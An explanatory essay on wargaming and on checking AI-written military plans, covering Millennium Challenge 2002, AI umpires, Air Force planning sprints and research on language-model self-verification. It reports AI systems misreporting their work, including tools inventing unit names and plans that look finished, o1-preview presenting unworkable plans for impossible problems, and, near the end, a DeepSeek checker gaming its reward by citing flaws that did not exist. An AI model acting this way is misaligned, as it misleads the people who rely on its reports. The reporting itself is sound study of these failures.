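In a wargame, people play out a plan against an enemy before anyone carries it out. The attraction is that an opponent who is trying to win may find flaws that nobody on the staff would have thought to plant. Military staffs already wargame their courses of action before comparing them.

The game proceeds in turns. One turn from the first night of the river crossing might look like this, with invented results:

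| Step | Who takes it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Officers playing the brigade | Thirty boats start ferrying 1,200 soldiers across at 2 a.m. |
| Reaction | An officer playing the enemy | Artillery shells the boats as they return from the first wave |
| Counteraction | Officers playing the brigade | The brigade's guns fire on the enemy's artillery |
| Adjudication | An umpire | Seven boats sink, so the last 12 soldiers need a fifth wave |
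| Record | A recorder | The plan needs spare boats |

Adjudication means deciding, by rule, model or umpire, what happens when the sides act. The staff then change the plan or play the next turn. They rarely have time to play all fourteen days, so they play only the events that matter most.

In American headquarters, the intelligence officer who assessed the enemy for the planners usually also plays the enemy in the wargame. The game may therefore repeat a mistake in that assessment instead of exposing it.

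### What half an hour of play can reveal

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team asked an AI system called Donovan, which ran on GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked valid, but thirty minutes into the game the players realised that it didn't account for limits on their resources. One player still deferred to the system and said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

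The game exposed the flaw, but a feasibility check might have found it before anyone started playing. Wargames are more useful for finding flaws that appear only when an enemy reacts, such as the lack of spare boats.

Winning a wargame is much weaker evidence, because the plan has beaten only the few responses that one opponent tried. As with random tests of bridge cuts, the game can easily miss a rare response that would defeat the plan. Losing isn't conclusive either, because the umpire may have been wrong about the boats.

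### People and programs as players

In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper for RAND, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) define a simulation as a model of how the parts of a system interact over time. They call it a war game if people make some or all of the key decisions. In a "closed" simulation, the user presses a button and the computer runs it to the end.

A closed simulation could play the river crossing 10,000 times overnight with different weather and luck. But, as in the COA-Bench experiment, its enemy can take only the actions a programmer provided. A person playing the enemy can try something else, but the staff may have time for only one such game. Many modern wargames combine the two, with people choosing the moves and a computer calculating the results.

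A computer that calculates the results of combat needs a rule for who wins when the forces meet. One of the oldest comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. If x attackers and y defenders can all fire at each other, then

dx/dt = −b·y and dy/dt = −a·x

where a and b are the rates at which one attacker and one defender put enemies out of action. It follows that a·x² − b·y² stays constant during the fight, so the side with the larger starting value of a·x² or b·y² wins if both fight to the end.

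Suppose the brigade's 1,200 soldiers attack 800 defenders. If each defender is twice as effective as an attacker, the attackers win with 400 soldiers left, but if the ratio is two and a half, the defenders win with about 250 left. The staff would need to know this ratio quite precisely, although it depends on training, cover, darkness and fear. An error in the ratio can make the predicted winner wrong even if a computer solves the equations correctly.

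### A base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal thought that much American combat modelling had this problem. They wrote that the Defense Department was becoming critically dependent on combat models and didn't appreciate that many of them rested on "a base of sand". Developers seldom verified or evaluated the models well, and people were confused about what the models assumed. The department was paying to connect models but showed far too little interest in whether the models' lessons were valid.

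These critics were insiders whose paper grew out of a workshop of scientists who had all built and used military models. They called the department's approach "fatally flawed" and proposed a new office to sponsor work that could give the models a firmer basis, such as historical research and comparisons between models. Even then, they didn't expect certainty, because they regarded military science as a social science with variables that nobody can measure accurately. They advised using models to explore possibilities and make assumptions visible, and warned against treating them as "answer machines".

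The complaint dates back to at least 1975, when John Stockfisch called for "a major reallocating of talent from model building to fundamental empirical work" (quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle*, 2017).

Later tests of Lanchester's equations against real battles have given mixed support at best. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared the equations with daily records from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic versions fitted the records particularly well, and several different versions fitted about equally well, so a modeller couldn't use these battles to choose between them.

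The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, has also found problems in how the Defense Department runs its wargames. It reported in 2023 that military organisations had difficulty getting information about one another's wargames, and that the services lacked standard education and qualifications for the people who run them.

Casualty forecasts can be far too high, as one was before the 1991 Gulf War. In December 1990 a Brookings Institution paper, *War with Iraq: What Price Victory?*, estimated that roughly 3,000 to 16,000 Americans would be killed or wounded. Its author had built one of the combat models that Davis and Blumenthal list as examples. The actual total was 615, with 148 Americans killed in battle and 467 wounded. The low end of the forecast was about five times the actual total, and the high end about 26 times. The Dupuy Institute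 cites the paper alongside a newspaper column headlined "Most Experts Really Blew It This Time", published on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in January that the United States would win decisively, with losses below 1,000. He based this on the Iraqi army's weakness in mobile armoured warfare. One accurate forecast doesn't show that expert judgement beats modelling, since other experts expected far heavier losses. But a commander who saw only the model's range would have had no warning that the true figure could lie so far outside it.

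### Nineteen ships in ten minutes

People who run wargames can also overrule the model. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million experiment that involved 13,500 service members and combined live exercises with simulated combat. Its purpose, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for fighting wars. Blue, the American side, faced Red, a country resembling Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, had promised "free play" in which Red could win.

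Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, bases his account on the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials. Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed Blue's fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper recalled as "five, maybe ten minutes".

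Real troops were waiting to practise a forced landing and were available for only 36 hours. The landing made no sense without a Blue fleet, so Kernan had the control group refloat the ships. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. Red's side heard a different reason. According to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare.

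The National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) publishes part of Van Riper's report to his superiors, in which he describes how the count of sunk ships changed. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage from the simulated hits. The control group then ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. According to Van Riper, the group reached this number by working out the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

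The simulation also had a fault that put Blue at a disadvantage. Nobody had noticed that some of Blue's defensive missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer later removed every hit from an air-launched missile, which saved one ship, the cruiser Antietam. Checking whether the result depended on the fault was better than discarding the result.

The control group later went further, forbidding Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and ordering it to leave its air defences where Blue could destroy them. On 5 August, when Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four defended islands, the control group had Red script the surrender of two. Van Riper had already stepped down as commander after six days.

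The participants drew different lessons. Van Riper concluded that the experiment could only be presented as training and had not credibly tested the concepts. Kernan told reporters in September that some concepts deserved "immediate investment", according to Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002). General B. B. Bell, who had commanded Blue, called the attack "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson". In its final report, Joint Forces Command called the experiment the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", but also acknowledged, in a passage Zenko quotes, that the control group had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

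Van Riper distrusted the concepts before the game began and wanted to expose their weaknesses, so he was not a neutral witness. One simulated attack also can't establish that a real fleet would have lost nineteen ships. But the official report supports his main complaint. The reset is easier to defend, because thousands of people could still learn something after the ships were restored. It is harder to defend Joint Forces Command's use of Blue's victory as evidence that the concepts worked, because the second game was scripted and couldn't show that.

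The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes an older case, the Japanese navy's wargame before the battle of Midway in 1942, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of aircraft carriers. About a month later, the fleet lost four carriers at Midway. The umpires may have been right about the attack they were judging, which came from bombers based on the island. In the real battle, those bombers hit no carriers, and dive bombers from American ships did the damage. But cancelling the losses made it easier for the staff to avoid asking what the fleet would do without its carriers.

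### How steady is an AI umpire?

Umpires have argued for two centuries about how much freedom they should have. In the 1820s, players of Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame, settled combat with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) uses this history to study AI systems that grade work with no single correct answer. It takes up an argument by the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin that the adjudicator is "the dominant player", because whoever decides the results controls the reality everyone else sees.

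Epstein compared three standard methods of adjudication. In the rigid method, fixed rules determine the result. In the semi-rigid method, the umpire may adjust the result the rules give, and in the free method, the umpire decides alone. Epstein tested the methods on 378 actions from nine games of an existing exercise, in which scripted players stated the odds that each action would succeed.

In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success. The rules turned this into a target of 9 on a twenty-sided die and added 2 to the roll for the player's arguments. The die showed 10, so the total was 12 and the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action and roll, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed. Because Epstein kept the rolls and actions fixed, he could count how often the outcome changed when he switched umpires or ran the same umpire again.

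| What changed | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, Opus 5 ruled again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Nothing, Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaced Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Replacing one company's model with another's changed only about 3 percentage points more of the results than the models' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that small difference. Giving the umpire a rule to start from made a much bigger difference. A headquarters that lets an AI system decide freely whether each part of a plan succeeds should expect a second run to reverse about one result in seven.

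The overall success rate can hide these reversals. A panel of four AI models changed 40 of the rules' 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only 8. The panel's rulings also didn't show when it was unreliable. Wide disagreement among the models didn't predict which results would change, and no model used the option to answer "not sure" in 1,511 individual rulings.

Some conclusions were more fragile than others. One published finding, that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings across the nine games, and every rerun of a judge changed the number of games in which this happened. Another finding depended on 190 rulings, and only one rerun changed it, in one game. A commander can likewise check how much a wargame's result depends on particular rulings. If the river crossing succeeds only because the umpire ruled that the second bridge survived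 day three, that ruling needs more attention than the final score.

Epstein's paper has not been peer reviewed, covers one exercise, and measures only whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct. His rigid rule also shows why consistency isn't enough. Before any adjustment for arguments, the rule gives players exactly the chance they claim, so a player who claims 80% instead of 60% gets 80%. An overconfident AI planner would consistently do very well under this rule.

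He suggests using fixed rules for everything a program can check, leaving the rest to a judge, and reporting how much of the result depends on the judge. For a military plan, the program would check the fuel and timings, while the judge would still have to assess the enemy's willingness to fight.

### Language models as the enemy

A language model could also play the enemy, which would let the planner play many more games than human opponents have time for. Such games are useful only if the model behaves somewhat like a real enemy.

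Early experiments with language models gave reasons for doubt. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional nations, and all five models they tested sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. That year Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often agreed with the experts overall but differed on particular choices. Their decisions hardly changed when the researchers told them to simulate players who were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

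That last result matters most for testing a plan, because the staff may want to know how the plan fares against both a cautious general and a reckless one. If the model plays both the same way, two games provide little more evidence than one.

An artificial opponent also has to understand the battlefield. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions drawn from real matches on a Chinese wargaming platform. People scored 79.9 on understanding the situation, and the best AI model scored 58.2. On questions that required an overall analysis of a complex situation, people scored 85.9 and the best model scored 37.5. An opponent that misreads the situation this badly will lose to poor plans and make them look good.

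These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may play much better. But winning more games wouldn't show that a model imitates a particular enemy. A real general may fear his own government, or attack at a bad moment because he promised to. A planner who prepares only for the best possible opponent could be surprised by what such a general does.

### One model in three roles

The cheapest arrangement is to have one family of models write the plan, play the enemy and adjudicate. The models may make the same mistake in all three roles, so the roles may not work as separate checks.

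Suppose the planner wrongly believes that the boats can cross in a strong current. A separate opponent might notice the mistake and delay the fight until the river rises. A separate umpire might rule that the boats drift past the landing site. If each has an even chance of noticing, independently of the other, both will miss the mistake 25% of the time. If both are copies of the planner and share its belief, they could miss it almost every time. Playing a thousand games with different weather and luck wouldn't fix this, because the copies would apply the same belief in every game.

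On 1 July 2025, students at the US Army War College used an AI system called Donovan while drafting American policy on a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their proposals nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan, and the human facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. One anecdote can't support a claim that broad, particularly since the scenario and the students' papers didn't mention Taiwan either. It does show that a second participant who starts from the same documents may overlook the same issue.

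Using models from different companies should help, but it's unclear how much. In Epstein's experiment, the models from two companies disagreed with each other only slightly more than each did with itself. Without correct answers to compare against, the experiment can't show whether the models agreed because they were right or because they had learned the same errors. Companies train their models on much of the same public writing about war, which could teach them the same errors.

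A headquarters can test for shared errors by changing the assumptions. It could tell the umpire that the current stops the boats and check whether the plan provides for that, or let an engineer who has measured the river overrule the model. It could also give the opponent intelligence that the planner never saw. These measures add information from outside the model family, which more games between copies of the model can't do.

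### Why play if the result proves so little?

Defenders of wargaming usually value it for the practice it gives people in making decisions and the questions it forces them to ask, and don't claim that it predicts what will happen. After the Second World War, Admiral Chester Nimitz wrote that players at the US Naval War College had fought the war with Japan so often and in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised him. This is a participant's recollection, and hindsight makes it easier to see which games resembled the war. But officers who have played many different campaigns may well recognise danger sooner, even if no single game matched the real campaign.

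Bell's career after Millennium Challenge supports this defence. He called the defeat a "eureka" moment and estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams. Zenko concludes that the experiment was highly useful, although it failed as a test of the concepts. He also reports that Blue had been vulnerable largely because it kept to well-known American tactics. This finding is useful whether or not a real enemy would have sunk all nineteen ships.

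Downes-Martin likewise argues that the players' reasons are more valuable than their decisions. If the officer playing the enemy shells the returning boats because they are empty and slow, the commander learns something about the plan that doesn't depend on the umpire's count of seven.

Most of these benefits go to the people who play. A commander who reads that an AI-written plan won 9,400 of 10,000 automated games learns how often it won in the model but gets no practice in carrying it out. A commander with one evening to decide might do better to play the first night of the crossing against an officer who has read the plan and is trying to defeat it.

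## What have trials shown about checking AI-written plans?

An AI system may produce ten plans when a commander asks for one, and someone has to read them. The US Air Force has published some figures from a series of short experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compares the results with the work of military crews. After the first sprint of 2025, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

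### Ten plans in eight seconds

Six company teams and one military team took part in the second sprint, DASH-2, in the summer of 2025. Their tools had to choose the best available weapon system for each target, a practical task related to the weapon-target assignment problem. The developers first watched crews do this without help, then built tools to assist them.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the account of Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project. The AI tools generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to write three, so the tools were about 400 times faster per plan. But Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that their errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*,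 he gave the example of a tool that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor to find its target without accounting for cloudy skies.

Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive, reporting that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true, because people and programs can make different kinds of mistakes equally often. An officer used to correcting tired colleagues' mistakes may not think to check whether a program accounted for clouds. The release also gives no error rate for the people, so "on par" could describe a high standard or a low one.

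According to the release, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two thirds of the invalid ones had a common cause. Fixing that cause would remove most of the bad recommendations at once, and a rule against firing infrared weapons through cloud is easy to add to a feasibility check. But ten plans from such a tool are not independent, so on a cloudy day all ten could contain the same mistake, and a commander might find their agreement reassuring.

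### Ninety-six seconds a plan

Suppose the AI system writes the ten plans and the staff must review them all within their usual 16 minutes. They would have 96 seconds per plan, less than a third of the 320 seconds they spent on each plan when they wrote their own.

| Time to check one plan | Plans the staff can check in 16 minutes |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 32 |
| 96 seconds | 10 |
| 320 seconds | 3 |
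| 16 minutes | 1 |

If checking a plan takes as long as writing one, staff who could have written three plans can check only three in the same time. The checking burden grows with the number of plans. According to Henley, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. At 96 seconds each, checking 6,000 solutions would take 160 hours.

A commander can carry out only one plan, so the staff don't have to check every plan an AI system produces. If 70% of the system's plans are sound and flaws occur independently, at least one of three plans will be sound 97% of the time. Suppose also that a 96-second check catches 30% of flawed plans and a 320-second check catches 70% (both rates are invented), and that neither rejects a sound plan. A plan that passes the quick check then has a 23% chance of being flawed, compared with 11% for one that passes the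 slow check. On these figures, the staff should ask for three plans and use the slow check.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, wants staff to explore many courses of action, even if they carry out only a few, because this keeps options open as the situation changes. A bomber, for example, can approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling and other support. This is an advantage, but staff still need to check an option before they use it, and they may have less time if they leave the check until then.

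### Who judged the plans "viable"?

The third sprint, DASH-3, began in September 2025 with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. It required fuller plans, with supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Some problems were ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after their own were attacked. Others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

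Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those people produced. The tools needed less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

Ohlund explained some of the limits of this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and allowed them one hour. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally work with classified performance data but had unclassified approximations for the experiment. They received about 20 pages to read beforehand and forgot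 or misremembered parts of the material under pressure.

Before the tool that scored 97% was run, its developers put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the algorithm could use. The tool's time of less than a minute doesn't include this work. The 97% is also the best tool's score. Neither account gives the other tools' scores, so a headquarters that bought one of them couldn't assume it would do as well.

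The DASH-3 simulation mostly left out weather. Organisers instead told the crews about its effects, such as an airfield closing. The mistake Claude described after DASH-2 depended on cloud between a weapon and its target, so DASH-3 provides little evidence that the tools had stopped making it.

Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If a tool had an independent 97% chance of getting each step right, and nobody corrected mistakes between steps, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time.

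The result still has some value despite these caveats. In war, officers face stress and unfamiliar problems, and a tool that retains the information it is given can help them. The 48% figure also suggests that commanders should check their own staff's hurried plans more carefully than they probably do.

The lack of detail about the grading is more serious. Neither the release nor Ohlund's interview explains what made a plan "viable and tactically valid". They also don't say how many plans the Air Force graded, who graded them, or whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine.

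Documents about related trials give some idea of what the Air Force looks for. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes a September 2024 sprint on the same task, in which the organisers considered the tools' speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. "Completeness" meant that a tool had accounted for all the assets and hadn't left out any good option that was physically possible and tactically sound. A call for companies to join a sprint on this task, posted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, included a plan to count how many decision opportunities people recognised or missed. Neither document shows how the Air Force decided whether a plan passed in DASH-3.

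Whatever the method was, the 97% is a pass rate, so it depends on the graders as well as the plans. If graders passed every sound plan and 60% of the flawed ones, a 97% pass rate would mean that 7.5% of the plans were flawed. The graders in DASH-3 were clearly stricter than that with people's options, since they rejected 52% of them. But they may have found omissions easier to spot in a hurried officer's options than in an algorithm's.

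The word "viable" can also cover plans that still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Such plans could reasonably count as viable, but a commander who hears "97% viable" may expect plans that are ready to carry out.

Academic studies of AI planners usually publish their scoring rules, so readers can see what a high score means. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested a language model's plans for an attack across a river with four bridges in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then lost still earned 10 points, so an attack could score well and leave nobody to hold the far bank. The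 enemy's ground forces moved to fixed positions to defend the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, so a good score is evidence only of how well a plan works against that kind of enemy.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used a rubric instead. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945 and graded each decision on target selection, use of resources, timing and preservation of the force. A separate score for legal compliance let readers tell an illegal plan from a slightly late one, which a single pass mark would not. Some small models meant for battlefield hardware made decisions that broke the law of war in nearly 70% of cases.

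### What the 2026 trials added

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools from different companies in a larger experiment, MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third built a course of action around the match. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that crews served as "expert evaluators" who looked for limitations in the tools' reasoning. Developers sat directly behind them and quickly made changes. The experiment's lead said the volume and quality of the courses of action rose remarkably in the second week.

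This is a sensible way to improve software, but it doesn't test it well because the tool may only have stopped making the mistakes that these evaluators notice. The same problem arises with a planner that learns from its reviewers' decisions. A second group that hadn't worked with the developers could test whether the tool had really improved.

One captain said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time. That is 8 to 12 minutes a task, which must include any checking the team did. Nobody reported how long the checking took or how many errors got through. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was continuing, but that early trends showed much faster decisions and pointed to more viable options for commanders.

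The Air Force held another DASH in July. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes software that gave crews and companies immediate measurements of how the decision process had gone in each trial. A photograph published with the release shows analysts studying data on the operators' workload. The release includes no accuracy or viability figure to compare with the previous year's 97% and 48%.

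Such a figure may also become harder to produce. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". These problems are more like the decisions in an operational plan. Two experienced graders could disagree about such a plan without either making a mistake.

### A brigade staff checks its own order

Staffs that have used AI in ordinary planning describe the checking in more detail. Three officers from a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division described an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Their lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed him. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders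 this way, each in about 23 hours.

The drafts looked finished but contained errors. Some units had the wrong designation, and phase lines, which mark stages of an advance on the map, appeared in reverse order. The tool invented plausible names for control measures that weren't in the original order, and some of its travel-time calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers call this problem "hidden confidence" because the text gives no sign of which parts are wrong.

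In the river-crossing plan, the engineers reach the river at hour 6 and finish the second bridge at hour 11, when the tanks arrive. If the engineers' drive takes an hour longer than the plan states, they finish the bridge at hour 12, and the tanks wait on the bank for an hour, perhaps under artillery fire.

According to the officers, the heads of the staff sections caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as correct until they had checked it. That is encouraging, though a staff can report only the errors it found. The conditions for checking were also unusually good. The officers had kept AI out of the development of courses of action, so they knew what the order was supposed to contain, and they had a transcript of the planner's own words, the order from division and a map. They were checking whether a draft matched their own plan, which is much easier than checking whether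 someone else's plan will work.

The same staff also used AI to question the plan. The brigade's executive officer had a tool generate pointed questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, and took them into a meeting. Using AI to ask questions seems a safer place to start than using it to write the answers, because a bad question wastes a minute or two of the staff's time, while an invented unit designation could send soldiers to the wrong place.

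### When nothing in the text is wrong

A plan can be flawed even when no sentence in it contains an error. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes months of planning with language models at U.S. Forces Japan, the headquarters for American forces in that country. Denzel warns that the models' skill at organising material allows "unresolved choices to hide behind orderly structure".

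Suppose an AI-written plan for the river crossing lists two objectives, to hold the crossing for fourteen days and to keep the brigade fit for a later advance. Each has its own tasks, timings and measures of success, and these are all consistent with one another. On day six the enemy attacks in strength. The brigade can hold the crossing only if it commits its reserve, which would leave it too weak to advance. The plan doesn't state which objective takes priority.

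Checks for feasibility and completeness wouldn't find this flaw, because the plan breaks no limits and gives every task a unit, a place and a time. An AI critic might notice the conflict, but if the planner responded by adding a paragraph on "balancing" the two objectives, the text would look better without telling the commander which objective has priority. Denzel argues that such a priority can't be found in the data. A commander has to choose it and take responsibility.

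He found that the models' flawed frameworks could still be useful. When his team asked the models to describe the headquarters' role, they produced several neat frameworks, but each put one role above the others and distorted the rest. New frameworks took so little effort to produce that the planners could compare many of them and see where each failed. They concluded that no single framework fitted, and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

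Denzel's evidence is his own experience, and he admits that staffs wrote balanced plans to avoid hard choices long before AI. He thinks AI has made this easier. Before AI, building a coherent plan took so long that planners had to dwell on the difficult parts. A reviewer can restore some of that attention by asking, for each pair of objectives, which one gives way if the brigade can't achieve both. A plan with five objectives has ten pairs, so a reviewer can finish this check in an evening.

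### People ask for help where they can check least

The brigade's section heads were checking work in their own fields. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025 in which a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model. The students, by contrast, used it more when they were working outside their own expertise. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities, and when they consulted the model they often found its answers redundant.

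People need the most help with what they know least, so the person who receives the answer may be the one least able to find a subtle error in it. The study relied on surveys and records of use and didn't count errors, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. A headquarters could reduce the risk by letting anyone ask the AI system about logistics but requiring a logistics officer to check the answer before it enters the plan.

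The rule is harder to follow in experiments like MASH, where an air battle manager has to prepare plans for a general to choose from. The plans combine aircraft with space and cyber operations, and there may be no one on the crew who is an expert in all three.

### Approval at speed

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress heard concerns about fast approvals at a hearing on AI in military targeting on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure human control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

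The hearing was about targets, and checking a target differs from checking a plan. A reviewer of a target asks whether a building matches its database entry, whether civilians are inside and whether the strike would be lawful. Much of this depends on facts that already exist, some of which a recent photograph may settle, whereas a reviewer of a plan has to judge what an enemy will do over two weeks.

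A target check can still fail if the data is outdated. Later that month, three senators asked for an investigation into public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in an American strike in Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish the reported failures. Even if an investigation confirmed the failures, they would be evidence about target data, not about how well people review courses of action.

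The warning about speed does apply to plans. A log may show that an officer approved ten plans in 16 minutes, but not whether the officer read them closely or only skimmed the headings. A commander can learn more from how often reviewers reject plans and the reasons they give.

### Do AI systems check plans better than they write them?

If people have only 96 seconds to check each plan, a headquarters will be tempted to have an AI system check it instead. This would be a good idea if AI systems were better at checking plans than at writing them, as the intuition behind P versus NP suggests.

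Early results were poor. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Subbarao Kambhampati gave GPT-4 a hundred problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning test about stacking blocks. GPT-4 alone wrote valid plans for 40 of them. When a second copy of GPT-4 checked each plan and sent it back if it found a fault, the number rose to 55, but the checker approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. When the validator VAL did the checking instead, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 88 of the problems.

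Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati extended the test in 2024, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. One of their tasks was graph colouring, an NP-complete problem that involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 solved 16% of these problems on its first attempt. When it checked its own answers, its score fell to about 2%, largely because it rejected correct ones. With a correct checker it did much better, and most of the gain remained when the only feedback was to try again. GPT-4 improved because it had more attempts and a reliable signal for when to stop.

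In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues used these results to design LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of outside critics checks it. If any critic rejects the plan, its objections go back to the model, which tries again. Programs check timing and resources, and language models may help judge style or preference. The system releases a plan only when every critic accepts it, so the plan is as reliable as the critics are. For the river crossing, this would work well for fuel and bridge timings, but nobody knows how to write a reliable critic for the claim that the enemy will hold back its reserve until day five.

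Models newer than GPT-4 reason at length before they answer. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved nearly 98% of standard Blocksworld problems. But when they gave it 100 problems with no solution, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans that couldn't work for most of the rest. This failure matters because a commander may need an AI planner to report that no plan will get the brigade across by Thursday.

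Researchers now measure how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them, and call the difference the generation-verification gap. One definition, from Yuda Song and colleagues' 2025 conference paper *Mind the Gap*, is the gain in quality when a model writes many answers, checks them itself and keeps those it prefers. Suppose half of a model's plans are sound, and it approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones. Of every 100 plans, it approves 45 sound and 30 flawed, so 60% of the approved plans are sound and the gap is 10 percentage points. If it approved both kinds equally often, the gap would be zero.

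Song and colleagues found that one version of this gap grew with the amount of computation used to train a model. But most of the models they tested gained little from checking their own sudoku answers, even though sudoku is in theory much easier to check than to solve. Only the largest models gained much.

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Yefan Zhou and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they judge an answer. They used 15 models and 12 sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language. Models that were good at solving problems were generally better at checking answers too, though this varied with the difficulty of the problem. The errors of weak models were easier to detect than those of strong ones. If the same is true of plans, a better AI planner would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of those that remained.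 The subtle errors that Claude described after DASH-2 would fit this pattern.

The gap also depends on training. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and grades mathematical proofs. The developers had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore trained a checker first, then rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work accurately. They also found that a checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist, so they trained another model to test whether the reported flaws were real. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

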